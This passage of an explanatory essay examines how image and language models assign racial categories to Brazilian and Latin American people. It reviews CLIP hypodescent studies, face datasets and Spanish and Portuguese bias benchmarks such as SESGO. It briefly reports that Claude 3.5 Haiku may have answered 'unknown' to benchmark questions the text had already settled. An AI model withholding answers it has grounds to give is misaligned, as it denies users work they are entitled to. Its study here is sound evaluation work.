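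To get around the dilemma, Benthall and Haynes propose software that would look for patterns of segregation, for example in where people live and whom they know, without starting from racial labels. Developers would then use the groups it found to check whether a system treats people fairly. The idea has some appeal for Latin America because it would not require anyone to decide whether *parda* corresponds to Black.

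Hanna and colleagues think replacing race with such groups would be a serious mistake. People face discrimination because others see them as Black or Indigenous, so a measure that ignores those categories can miss the cause. Segregated housing also doesn't reliably show what happens in courts or at work. And people would probably interpret the new groups as races, as customers of ancestry-testing companies do with their genetic results. These are strong objections, particularly in Brazil, where employers classify people by race even if a computer doesn't.

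It is less clear how much models harden racial categories in practice. In IBGE's pilot in two Brazilian cities, some people chose a different category after hearing a one-sentence definition of *parda*, which gives some reason for concern. A chatbot that gives one definition to millions of people could plausibly have a similar effect. To test this, researchers would have to ask people their race before they start using a chatbot and again some months later, and compare their answers with those of people who don't use one.

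Researchers can measure discrimination without treating a racial label as permanent. Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing the measure of race to suit the question and explaining the choice. Besides declared and observed race, they discuss reflected race, the category that people believe others place them in, which suits research on how people experience discrimination. A dataset could record that Marina declared herself *parda* in 2026, that an employer classified her as *branca*, and that she believes the police see her as *preta*. Each entry would be useful for a different purpose, and training a model on all three would give it less basis for treating any one of them as her only true race.

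## What image models do with mixed and Brazilian faces

Images allow a more direct test than text of a model's rule for who belongs to a racial category, because a tester can show the model the same photograph several times and change only the labels it can choose from. Researchers have mostly used American labels, however, and the best-known experiments tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021.

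### How CLIP matches a face to a label

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million web images and their captions. One component turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training adjusted both components so that an image's list became more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to those of other captions.

Once CLIP is trained, users can sort pictures into any categories they like. They write candidate labels, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture. It always picks one, even if none fits, so with only these two labels it would classify a photo of Marina, the parda teacher from Belém, as Black or White.

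### Blended faces

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan tested whether CLIP follows the American rule of hypodescent in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (2022). They used the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised portraits of 597 volunteers in the United States who stated their own race or ethnicity. They used an image generator to blend Black, Asian and Latino faces into white faces of the same gender. Each series had 21 images, with the mixture changing by 5 percentage points at each step.

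The researchers made 1,000 series for each combination of group and gender. The next table shows how often CLIP preferred the Black, Asian or Latino label to the White one. The column headings give the share of the blend that came from the Black, Asian or Latino face.

| Faces blended with white faces | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
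| Black women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Black men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

Wolfe and colleagues conclude, mainly from the midpoint results for women, that CLIP has learned hypodescent. The evidence for men is weak. Only the Black-white blends passed 50%, and their 53.8% is hard to distinguish from an even split because the 1,000 series reuse a much smaller number of faces.

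The results for women are clearer, but they don't look much like the one-drop rule, under which a woman with one Black grandparent is Black. CLIP labelled fewer than a fifth of the women's faces that were 25% Black as Black, though such a face is only a rough stand-in for a woman with one Black grandparent. CLIP also showed stronger hypodescent for women than for men, and for Asian ancestry than for Black ancestry. Psychologists found the reverse in people, in the face-blending experiments that inspired the study.

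The results also don't fit a simple racial hierarchy. Wolfe and colleagues measured whether each picture was closer to pleasant words such as "peace" or unpleasant ones such as "prison". Pictures closer to the Black label tended to be closer to the unpleasant words, with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women, while pictures closer to the Asian label tended to be closer to the pleasant words. CLIP stopped assigning the White label soonest for Asian-white women, but if low status were driving the labels, it should have done so soonest for Black-white faces.

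A simpler explanation is that CLIP uses the label "White" sparingly for everyone. In its developers' tests on FairFace, the photo collection with seven racial labels, CLIP chose "White" for only 58.3% of the people annotators had labelled White, but it agreed with the annotators on 91.3% of everyone else. Most of the people labelled White presumably would not call themselves mixed, so the tendency isn't specific to mixed faces.

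The similarity scores suggest how this happens. As a face in the Black-white male series became whiter, its similarity to the Black label fell, while its similarity to the White label barely changed. For example, if the White label scored 0.27 for every face in a series and the Black label fell evenly from 0.31 to 0.25, the midpoint face would score 0.28 for Black, and CLIP would label it Black. If the White label scored 0.29 throughout, CLIP would label the same face White. The midpoint result depends heavily on how high each label scores overall, which could reflect how caption writers use the words as much as any rule about ancestry.

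The blends with Latino faces are the hardest to interpret from a Latin American point of view. A volunteer who identified as Latina in Chicago might be considered *branca* (white) in Brazil. Blending her face with a white American's would then produce a white face with no mixed ancestry, so hypodescent would not apply.

### When "mixed race" is an option

Wolfe and colleagues also compared the Black-white male faces with the labels "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race". On average, the faces in the middle of the series were closer to "mixed race" than to "Black" or "White", so part of the apparent hypodescent came from offering only two labels. Brazil's census has an intermediate category, so a test without one would be a poor measure of how CLIP handles Brazilian faces.

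But CLIP seems to associate "mixed race" more with faces nearer the Black end than with even mixtures. Similarity to that label fell as the faces became whiter, when it should have peaked at the midpoint. The label "multiracial" scored below even "White", perhaps because people rarely use it in captions. A tester who tried only that word would wrongly conclude that CLIP had no intermediate category.

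People also use the intermediate category less readily than the others. In six experiments by Chen and Hamilton (2012), participants labelled blended Black-white faces "Multiracial" less often and more slowly than they labelled Black faces "Black" and white faces "White". A fair comparison between a model and people therefore has to give both the same options.

### Faces that are just "a person"

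In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used CLIP to compare 86,744 FairFace photographs with the dataset's seven racial labels and with "a photo of a person", which doesn't mention race.

| Annotators' label for the face | How often CLIP chose "person" |
|---|---|
| White | 47.9% |
| Middle Eastern | under 16.8% |
| Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian or Southeast Asian | 5.0% or less |

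White is therefore the closest thing CLIP has to an unmarked category. The difference was even larger for some combinations of race, age and gender. CLIP labeled at least 40% of white men in every age group as "person", but less than 15% of Black women in any age group.

This default fits the morphing results. If CLIP treats a white face as an ordinary face, even modest departures from it may be enough to produce a racial label. The same default would fit Mexico poorly, since the ordinary citizen in Mexico's national story is mestizo. A model that mentions race for most Mexican faces but not for white ones is using a default that did not come from Mexico.

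Wolfe and Caliskan connect their results to American society because CLIP's developers used words and titles from English-language Wikipedia to search for training images. But not all English captions are American, and neither CLIP study tested a model trained on another country's captions, so the results may not be specific to the United States.

### Is the pattern American?

Wolfe and colleagues mention a psychological explanation that would apply in any country. People may pay more attention to features they see less often and first encounter later in life, so a mixed face looks to them like a member of the less familiar group. They also cite research in which people with more experience of Black faces were more likely to classify mixed faces as white. A model trained mostly on photographs of white people could behave similarly, wherever the photographs came from. Researchers could test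 this by training copies of a model on photographs with captions from the same country, varying only the proportion of white faces.

Training in more languages does not remove the problem. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested four multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages and still found racial and gender bias. They used FairFace photographs to test for racial bias, so the racial categories were the same in every language.

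Experiments with people in the United States and Brazil give a better idea of what an American pattern would look like. Chen and colleagues found attention to parentage in Americans but not in Brazilians. The CLIP experiments could not test for this because the model was given only a face.

The blends also can't show whether CLIP relies more on skin tone or on other features, because the two change together at every step. A tester could separate them by editing one portrait into four versions that combine darker or lighter skin with more African or more European features. If a model labels the dark-skinned face with European features Black, but not the light-skinned face with African features, it relies mainly on skin tone, as Brazilians did. The opposite result would suggest that it gives more weight to features than Brazilians do.

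In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, participants classified portraits after reading about either social advantages that favoured white people or a major social change that favoured Black people. According to *Black, white or multicultural*, Americans who were more supportive of status hierarchies saw more people as Black when they felt the existing order was under threat. Brazilians with similar views did not. This kind of hypodescent protects a group's position, a motive CLIP does not have. CLIP may have learned the average result of such judgements from captions, but a fixed preference for one label does not show that it did.

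Brazilians could label Wolfe and colleagues' blended faces, which would be the most direct check. If, given only the options Black and white, they also labeled most of the women's faces at the Black-white midpoint as Black, CLIP's answers would be compatible with both countries' systems. If most said white, CLIP would be closer to the American pattern, provided Americans still chose Black.

### Brazilian faces

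*When AI Describes Race?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examined caption-writing models using FairFace, another face collection, UTKFace, and a new Brazilian dataset, TSE. The paper describes TSE as "self-hetero-identified", which suggests that both the people themselves and others supplied the labels. The models often treated white as the default and mentioned other races explicitly, at rates that varied by group. The study found that existing models capture Brazilian racial categories poorly.

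These results extend the finding about unmarked whiteness to models other than CLIP and to Brazilian faces. They are weaker evidence that models follow an American rule. A model could describe a parda woman as "a Black woman", "a Latina woman" or just "a woman", and all three would miss the Brazilian category. Only the first might come from hypodescent. The second would come from the American list of categories, and the third might reflect a habit of not mentioning race, which many users would prefer.

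Models also link faces to countries. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, compared FairFace photographs with labels such as "a person from China". They listed up to ten countries for each racial group, including Brazil for white, Latino and Black people. One of the four models, BLIP-2, matched 67% of white faces with the United States and 80% of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo.

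The United States was in the list for Black people too, so the country's frequency in captions can't be the whole explanation. BLIP-2 seems to associate being American with being white. Another model, OpenCLIP, favoured Ethiopia and Brazil for Black faces. A chatbot with similar associations might guess the wrong country for a white Brazilian's photograph and then use that country's racial categories. But nobody can tell someone's nationality from their face, so the test had no correct answers.

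The largest set of Brazilian faces with official labels is *UFPR-PEs*, built at the Federal University of Paraná. It contains 547,519 face images from videos of 5,103 elected politicians, labelled with the race or colour the politicians declared in electoral records.

In the benchmark, face recognition software has to match a face from a video with the right person among 70,861 official portraits. The software does not classify anyone by race. The developers use the race labels only afterwards, to compare accuracy between groups.

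| Images | Correct match on the first try |
|---|---|
| Easy | 99.97% |
| Medium | 98.97% |
| Hard | 19.10% |

Accuracy was close to perfect for every group on the easy and medium images. On the hard ones, it was highest for white politicians, followed by preta and parda politicians with very similar results, and lowest for *amarela* and Indigenous politicians. But when the right person might not be among the portraits, accuracy was highest for Indigenous politicians, so it is difficult to say that the system is generally worse for them.

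The low score on hard images is partly due to how the developers defined difficulty. They sorted the images by their similarity to the official portrait, as measured by face recognition software, so the hard set consists of pictures that such software was likely to get wrong. They also tested only one recognition model.

A system can recognise a woman's face without classifying her by race, whether people call her preta, parda or Black. The similar results for preta and parda politicians therefore do not mean that the software classifies the two groups as one race.

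*UFPR-PEs* could still be useful for a labelling test, because few other face collections include the category parda. Its developers kept the Portuguese word because they treat the category as a matter of appearance and social perception, and make no claim about descent. IBGE separates the category from descent somewhat less, since its definition mentions mixture. The developers also warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare. A tester would therefore need labels from Brazilian observers too, especially since employers often disagreed with political candidates' declarations.

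### Models as judges of race

Researchers increasingly use models to label faces because paying people to classify thousands of pictures is slow and expensive. They then use the labels as evidence for claims about bias, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into those claims.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three image generators with 150 prompts about occupations, places and surnames, such as "a person from Baltimore". Each system generated 100 images per prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then assigned every face to exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

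To check the labels, two members of the research team classified 300 of the images themselves. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786, and their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.715. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463, and the two humans often disagreed with each other. In disagreements over that category, the other label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%.

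Gemini tended to call people Hispanic when the two human raters saw them as White. CLIP also used the White label sparingly. But two raters are too few to show whether Gemini's judgement or theirs is more typical, even in the United States. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that Hispanic people can have any appearance and that the study's American focus limits it. The test also didn't allow Gemini or the raters to call anyone mixed.

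The judge's habits affect the study's main measure, which compares the generated faces with US census figures:

distance = ½ × the sum of the differences in each category's share, ignoring plus and minus signs

If human raters would label a generator's faces 60% White, 20% Hispanic and 20% other groups, matching the census, the distance would be 0. If Gemini labeled 10 of every 100 faces Hispanic instead of White, the distance would rise to 0.10 with the same pictures. The actual average distances were 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. An error of 0.10 could not explain all of the distance for any of these systems, but it would be far larger than the 0.002 gap between Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast.

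The comparison also sets race as people declare it in the census against race as Gemini ascribes it. Many people who declare themselves Hispanic would look white or Black to an observer, so even an excellent judge would not reproduce the census shares.

Other models also mislabel Latino faces, but they make different mistakes. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian. MMaDA-MixCoT labelled none of them correctly in tightly cropped pictures and often labelled them White or Indian. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), eight image generators produced faces of a stated race. A classifier recognised 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the white faces, but it labelled the Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino.

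These errors are evidence that the category is hard to see in a face, but not good evidence that the model follows American racial rules, since few Americans would call most Latinos East Asian. The list of categories can still be American even if the model applies it badly. Doh et al. argue in *Position* that the racial categories common in machine learning are centred on the United States and erase the experiences of mixed-race people.

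Researchers sometimes handle the confusion by merging the categories involved. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* combined Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" for its main analysis. This made the remaining comparisons more reliable, but the study therefore shows little about how generators portray Latinos specifically.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* relied on agreement instead. Three vision-language models labelled about seven million candidate images, and a face entered the labelled set when all three gave the race that its caption suggested. The scheme links Brazil with Latinos, so a Brazilian whom the models labelled Black could be left out. The method produces cleaner labels partly by favouring people whose appearance fits the models' categories, so a classifier trained on them would have fewer ambiguous faces to learn from.

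### From CLIP to chatbots

CLIP always ranks the labels it is given, but a chatbot can decline to guess, mention several categories or ask which country's form the user has in mind. Post-training influences which of these a chatbot does, and CLIP had no post-training, so its labels poorly predict what a chatbot would tell a user in Brazil.

A vision-language system's language model can also affect how the system labels faces by race. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* compared two systems with the same image component and the same later training data but different language models. One labelled about 98% of East Asian faces correctly, and the other about 77%. A developer who replaces only the language model could therefore change the racial labels the system gives.

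*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o, which people use as a chatbot. GPT-4o did best, matching FairFace's labels for 76.4% of 10,954 photographs when it had to choose between Black, Asian, Indian, Latino or Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White. It could therefore apply such a list fairly well when told to, and Gemini's results were similar. Neither test shows which categories the model would have chosen on its own or whether it could apply Brazil's, and newer models may behave differently.

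Brazilian election portraits would allow a fairer test of a current model. A tester could ask the model in Portuguese about each portrait, first without offering categories and then with the five census categories, and compare both sets of answers with the labels Brazilian observers choose.

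## What bias tests in Spanish and Portuguese show

In most bias tests for text, the question identifies a person as Black or white, and the tester checks whether the model's answer relies on a stereotype. The model doesn't have to work out anyone's race, so these tests can show what it associates with a group but not whom it would assign to that group. They are therefore better evidence about imported stereotypes than about imported categories or the one-drop rule.

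### How BBQ works

*SESGO*, the Spanish test built partly on racist sayings, follows the design of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an American test from 2022. BBQ presents each scene in two versions. Suppose a coach is complaining about two footballers, one Black and one white, and says that one of them is lazy. In the ambiguous version, the model gets no further information and has to say which player is lazy. It can choose the Black player, the white player or "unknown", and only "unknown" is correct.

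The disambiguated version adds the missing information, for example that the white player skipped training all week while the Black player came early every day. The correct answer is now the white player. If a model still answers "the Black player", a stereotype has overridden the text. An answer of "unknown" may reflect too much caution about calling anyone lazy.

BBQ also asks the question in a positive form, such as which player works hard. This exposes models that tend to pick the same person whatever the question is. Such a model would choose the same player both times, while a prejudiced model would choose the Black player for "lazy" and the white player for "hard-working".

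### Three ways to take a test abroad

The simplest way to test a model in another language is to translate the questions, which also makes languages easy to compare because the scenarios stay the same. But *SESGO* objects that translated tests put equivalent wording ahead of social relevance. If few Colombians hold a particular American stereotype, it hardly matters in Colombia that a model avoids it in Spanish. A failure is more informative, because the model probably did not learn the stereotype from Colombians.

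A second approach is to adapt each question to local life. *Insights from a Disaggregated Analysis of Kinds of Biases* (Ivetta, Maina and Benotti, 2025) uses a multilingual version of CrowS-Pairs, an American collection of paired sentences. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention, and the tester checks which one the model gives a higher probability. The multilingual version covers nine cultural settings, including Argentina.

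One pair shows why literal translation can fail. In the US version, one sentence describes a woman in a slum who won't have nice plants to show her visitors, and the contrasting sentence puts her in a villa. In Argentina, *villa* means a slum, so the Argentine version puts the poor woman in a *villa* and the rich one in a *country*, a gated estate.

Some sentences were harder to adapt. The team that built the multilingual version found no equivalent outside the United States for a sentence about a man called DeShawn and the Ku Klux Klan. A sentence about Mexicans and tacos often needed a more local nationality, while one about women's driving worked almost everywhere. Ethnicity and colour is the largest of the collection's nine bias categories, with about 30% of the pairs.

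Ivetta and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both preferred the stereotyped sentence in most languages, most strongly in US English and German. In Argentine Spanish, the strongest preference was for stereotypes about social class. This agrees with an Argentine survey in which 21% of respondents had experienced discrimination because of poverty.

The Argentine result looks more like local prejudice than prejudice from the United States, but the evidence is weak. The team wrote the Argentine sentences around Argentine stereotypes, so the test had little chance of finding US ones. The test also records only which sentence a model scores higher, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

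The third approach is to write new questions. *SESGO* combines new prompts with adapted ones, for a total of 4,156 in Spanish.

| Category | New prompts | Adapted from BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 744 | 574 |
| Gender | 18 | 666 |
| Xenophobia | 1,344 | 0 |
| Class | 408 | 402 |

The researchers took more prompts from BBQ where they thought American stereotypes also applied in Latin America. Almost all of the gender prompts come from BBQ, because stereotypes about women are similar in many Western countries. For racism, they kept BBQ questions about crime, drug use and low intelligence, and wrote new ones based on Latin American sayings, such as "Indio comido, indio ido" (Indigenous person fed, Indigenous person gone), which portrays Indigenous people as ungrateful.

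The researchers dropped all of BBQ's questions about nationality, which dealt with American stereotypes about Chinese and Indian immigrants or linked people from countries such as Syria and Pakistan with terrorism. The replacements come from hostile social media posts about migrants in Latin America, where the main target has often been Venezuelans. An American category such as "Latino" would be useless for measuring this prejudice, because it puts a Colombian and the Venezuelan migrant he resents in the same group.

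*SESGO*'s racial labels are less local than its stereotypes. The paper says it takes the labels from official censuses and gives "White person" and "Black person" as examples. But neither Colombia's census nor Mexico's has a white category, and the paper describes no prompts about mestizos. Other prompts rely on Colombian cues, such as historically Black surnames or a contrast between the Caribbean coast and the central highlands. A model that divided everyone into Black, white and Indigenous could still do well on the test.

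### What SESGO found about racism

The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 Instruct and an "uncensored" variant of that Llama model. Companies have since released much more capable models.

*SESGO* combines accuracy and the direction of errors in one score:

bias score = ± √((1 − accuracy)² + (F(Target) − F(Other))²)

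F(Target) is the share of all answers that are wrong in a way that harms the marginalised group, for example by calling the Black player lazy without evidence. F(Other) is the share that are wrong in a way that harms the other group. The best score is zero. A positive score means the first kind of error is more common, and a negative score means the second is.

Llama 3.1 Instruct answered 32% of all the ambiguous prompts correctly, and F(Target) was 0.139 higher than F(Other). Its score was therefore:

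√((1 − 0.320)² + 0.139²) = √(0.462 + 0.019) = 0.694

Out of every 100 ambiguous prompts, the model correctly answered "unknown" to 32, gave about 41 answers that harmed the marginalised group and gave about 27 that harmed the other group, which is a clear bias. But the score would still have been 0.68 if the 68 errors had been split evenly, because it depends much more on how often a model guesses than on which group its guesses harm.

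The plus or minus sign can also mislead, because it depends on the difference between the two kinds of error even when that difference is tiny. In one run on disambiguated prompts, DeepSeek R1 had an accuracy of 72.2% and no measurable difference between the two kinds of error. The paper reports its score as 0.000, which should mean a perfect result, but the square root comes to 0.278.

Two of the paper's results tables appear to have swapped captions. The overall scores in the table labelled "disambiguated" match the appendix's scores for ambiguous prompts almost exactly, and those in the other table match its scores for disambiguated prompts. The text also describes the Llama models as doing badly on ambiguous prompts, which makes sense only if the captions are reversed. The next table uses the corrected labels.

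| Model | Racism, ambiguous | Xenophobia, ambiguous | Racism, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.019 | 0.285 | 0.114 |
| DeepSeek R1 (7B) | 0.039 | −0.224 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.050 | 0.514 | −0.070 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.085 | 0.431 | −0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 Uncensored | 0.524 | 0.907 | −0.168 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.530 | 0.993 | −0.191 |

Four of the six models did well on the ambiguous racism prompts. The absolute value of a model's score can't be smaller than its error rate, so these models must have answered "unknown" more than 91% of the time. They rarely endorsed a racist stereotype, whether it came from Latin America or the United States.

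The same models did much worse on prompts about migrants. *SESGO* suggests that what models have learned about xenophobia in the United States does not transfer well to Latin America. If so, the models have learned an American idea of which groups need protection, although the prejudice in the prompts is local.

The difference may also have arisen because the models were better prepared for some of the racism prompts. About 44% of these came from BBQ, which Google and Anthropic have used to evaluate their models, while all the xenophobia prompts were new. The paper does not report separate scores for the 744 new racism prompts, which would help test this explanation.

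Claude's disambiguated score of −0.321, which on its face indicates a strong bias against white people, may reflect excessive caution rather than prejudice against either group. Across all categories, Claude got about 23% of the disambiguated prompts wrong, but the two kinds of harmful error differed by only about one percentage point. Many of its errors may have been "unknown" answers to questions that the text had already settled.

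The Llama results on ambiguous prompts are clear evidence of prejudice, but not of American influence, because all the racism prompts use stereotypes found in Latin America. The BBQ questions that the researchers rejected as too American would be a better test of American influence.

### The same questions in English and Spanish

*SESGO* also compares English BBQ prompts about race, gender and class with direct Spanish translations. These are the scores for the ambiguous versions.

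| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.369 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.1 Uncensored | 0.313 | 0.509 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| DeepSeek R1 (7B) | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.049 | 0.033 |

Four of the six models scored worse in Spanish, although the paper's text gives the number as three. The other two scored better, so the paper's conclusion that bias consistently increases in Spanish is too strong.

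Llama 3.1 Instruct guessed more often in Spanish than in English, but its guesses were no more prejudiced. For every 100 ambiguous prompts, it made about 35 errors in English and 55 in Spanish. Of these, 23 in English and 35 in Spanish harmed the marginalised group, which is roughly two-thirds in both languages. These figures seem to contradict the paper's claim that the Llama models discriminated more strongly when they answered incorrectly in Spanish.

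When the text contained the answer, all six models were more accurate in Spanish. Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, was right 91% of the time in Spanish and 83% in English. The four models that scored worse on ambiguous questions in Spanish may therefore just be more likely to name someone in that language, which helps when the text gives the answer but hurts when it doesn't.

This would mean that models' caution in English doesn't carry over to Spanish, which is a different problem from importing American stereotypes. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that it had designed and tested its safety measures mainly in English and from a US point of view. Research from January 2026 found that the groups most protected by models' refusals are the same in Portuguese as in English.

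### Black and white women in generated stories

Multiple-choice questions can't show how a model portrays people when it writes freely. In *Yet another algorithmic bias* (Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues, 2025), a team led from the University of Campinas in Brazil asked seven models to write a short story about a Black woman or a white woman. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Llama and the Brazilian model family Sabiá. The researchers collected 48 stories in Portuguese and 34 in English, then read them closely for recurring themes instead of counting words.

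The models' stories tied Black women to ancestry and resistance, and white women to self-discovery. One Black heroine knew she was writing a story of struggle that she would one day tell her children and grandchildren. ChatGPT gave another conversation the title "Black Woman Inspires Hope". When asked to remove the bias, the models mostly paraphrased their earlier stories.

These stereotypes are flattering, but they limit what a character can be. The Black woman has to represent a whole group, while the white woman has a personal problem to solve. This fits the idea that models treat white as the default, since the stories about white women apparently had little to do with being white, even though the prompt specified it.

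The pattern is harder to call American, because Brazil has its own Black movement and its writers also celebrate ancestry and resistance. A Brazilian model could have learned these themes from Brazilian texts. Sabiá's stories followed the same pattern as the American models' stories, which could mean that the themes are common in both countries or that the models learned from similar material.

The researchers discarded any story that contained English sentences when the prompt was in Portuguese. This made the collection cleaner but removed potentially useful evidence, because the mixed stories were the most obvious place to look for English influence.

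The prompts also had no intermediate category. The Portuguese version used *negra*, which Brazilian law applies to both preta and parda people, and the English version used "black". A follow-up could ask for stories about "uma mulher parda", to see whether the models write about her as they do about a Black woman, and about "uma mulher" (a woman), to see whether they mention race without being asked.

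Bonil and colleagues began the project after an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a story about a bank robbery. When they asked what the characters might look like, ChatGPT described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity". The link between dark skin and crime is a serious bias, but it is not specific to the United States.

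### Recognising racism in Brazilian Portuguese

A model may also have to recognise racism in what other people write, for example when a website uses it to moderate comments. *RacismoBR* (Vaz, Benevenuto and Gonçalves, 2026) presents a collection of Brazilian social media texts for testing this. Only Black researchers decided which texts were racist, because the team wanted the labels to reflect the knowledge of people affected by racism.

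GPT-4.1 and BERTimbau, a much smaller model for Brazilian Portuguese, scored highest. But results varied so much that the differences between the systems were not statistically significant. All of them performed poorly when the racism was implicit, politely worded or dependent on context.

The systems found a large share of the racist texts but also flagged many harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are racist. A system that flags 40 comments, including 18 of the racist ones, misses only two, but 22 of its 40 warnings are wrong. These false warnings could silence Brazilians who use racial words affectionately or write about racism they have experienced.

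Vaz and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded labels matter more than a sophisticated model. The similar scores show that a larger model did not help much, but they don't show that the labels helped. To test whether the labels matter, researchers would have to ask different groups of annotators to label the same texts, train a system on each set of labels and compare the results.

The paper's English abstract describes the annotators as "Black", a translation that could mean that they are all *preto* or that some are *pardo* and identify as *negro*. *Preto* and *pardo* annotators might disagree about remarks aimed at people of mixed descent.

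*RacismoBR* is more useful for finding out whether a model recognizes racism in Brazil than for finding out whose categories it applies. A model could miss a Brazilian insult because it detects mainly American ones, or because the insult is subtle enough to confuse many Brazilians too. Comparing the model's errors with those of Brazilian and American readers would help tell these explanations apart.

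### Rating oppression from a person's own words

The meaning of a racial label depends on the country. *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (Tran, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested this using 334 answers from an international survey about COVID-19 that asked people to describe their ethnic background in their own words. The answers came from ten countries and territories, including 50 from Brazil and 49 from Puerto Rico.

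Student researchers rated how much oppression each group had historically faced in the respondent's country, from 1 (little or none) to 5 (severe). Three models then rated the same answers. The researchers tried a basic prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with six rules for difficult cases.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the rules. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.852 with the human ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but matched them exactly only 61% of the time. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so it can be high even when many ratings don't match. If people rated four groups 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model rated them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be 1 although no rating matched.

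The correlation was highest in Brazil, at 0.86, compared with 0.82 in the United States, 0.75 in Puerto Rico and about 0.5 in Algeria and Madagascar. Brazil's lead over the United States is too small to mean much with only about 50 answers per country. Still, the result makes it likely that the models had learned something about Brazil's racial hierarchy.

Agreement with the students does not show that the models understood race as Brazilians do. The project was based mainly at the University of Rochester in New York State, and its annotators worked from academic publications, historical accounts and policy documents. A model could agree with them simply because it was trained on similar sources. Ratings by Brazilians would be a better standard for judging the models.

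The rules also include assumptions that fit Brazil poorly. Under Rule 4, the model should lean towards classifying someone with both privileged and oppressed ancestors as marginalised, especially in societies that have historically done the same. Tran and colleagues connect this to the American one-drop rule, which they don't endorse. They note that people of mixed African ancestry in Brazil may be placed in less marginalised categories.

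If Marina, the parda teacher from Belém, described herself as having white, Black and Indigenous ancestors, Rule 4 would push the model towards the rating for Black or Indigenous Brazilians. That rating might be a reasonable estimate of the discrimination she faces. But it would reflect the researchers' instruction, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned hypodescent.

Rule 3 has the opposite effect. It treats anyone who answers with only a nationality, such as "Brazilian", as a member of the country's dominant racial group. In Brazil, where parda is the largest census category and the national story celebrates mixture, many people who are not white could answer this way, and the rule would give them all a low oppression rating.

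When a respondent in Brazil wrote "Blanca", GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the group's historical oppression much higher than the students did. *Blanca* is Spanish for white, while the Portuguese word is *branca*. The model may have taken the spelling as a sign that the person was Hispanic and then treated her as a member of a minority, as an American might. It may also have misunderstood the word, and a single answer can't show which.

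The errors for Algeria suggest that models can apply the wrong hierarchy without using an American one. The models often rated people who called themselves Algerian or Arab Muslim as highly oppressed, citing colonisation, although these groups are the majority there. The ratings seem to reflect Algeria's history under foreign rule rather than the majority's position today.

Tran and colleagues come closer than *SESGO* to testing whether a model interprets the same label differently from one country to another, but they ask models how oppressed a group is rather than who belongs to it.

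### Predicting opinions in Chile and the United States

In mid-2026, Chilean news outlets reported that language models represented Americans more accurately than Chileans. Mardones (2026) wrote in *Sesgo en la IA* that accuracy in the United States varied most by race and political identity. In Chile, the models were less accurate for women, older people, religious people and those with less education. Taken at face value, this suggests that race affects how accurately models represent Americans but not Chileans.

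The research behind the reports does not support that conclusion. El Ciudadano's *Estudio evidenció que modelos de IA tienen menor precisión* (2026) gives the paper's title as *Auditing socio-demographic and cross-societal fairness in LLM-simulated public opinion*. The same three researchers, Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, reported very similar findings in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025), so the 2026 paper is probably a later version.

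In the earlier paper, researchers gave language models a description of a real survey respondent, including age, education, religion and political views, and asked them to predict how the person had voted or what the person thought about abortion. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical program on the same survey answers and used its accuracy as an upper limit. The relative score is the language model's accuracy divided by that limit.

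| Llama 13B's predictions | United States | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote, accuracy | 88% | 69% |
| Presidential vote, relative score | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Abortion, accuracy | 61% | 52% |
| Abortion, relative score | 0.87 | 0.54 |

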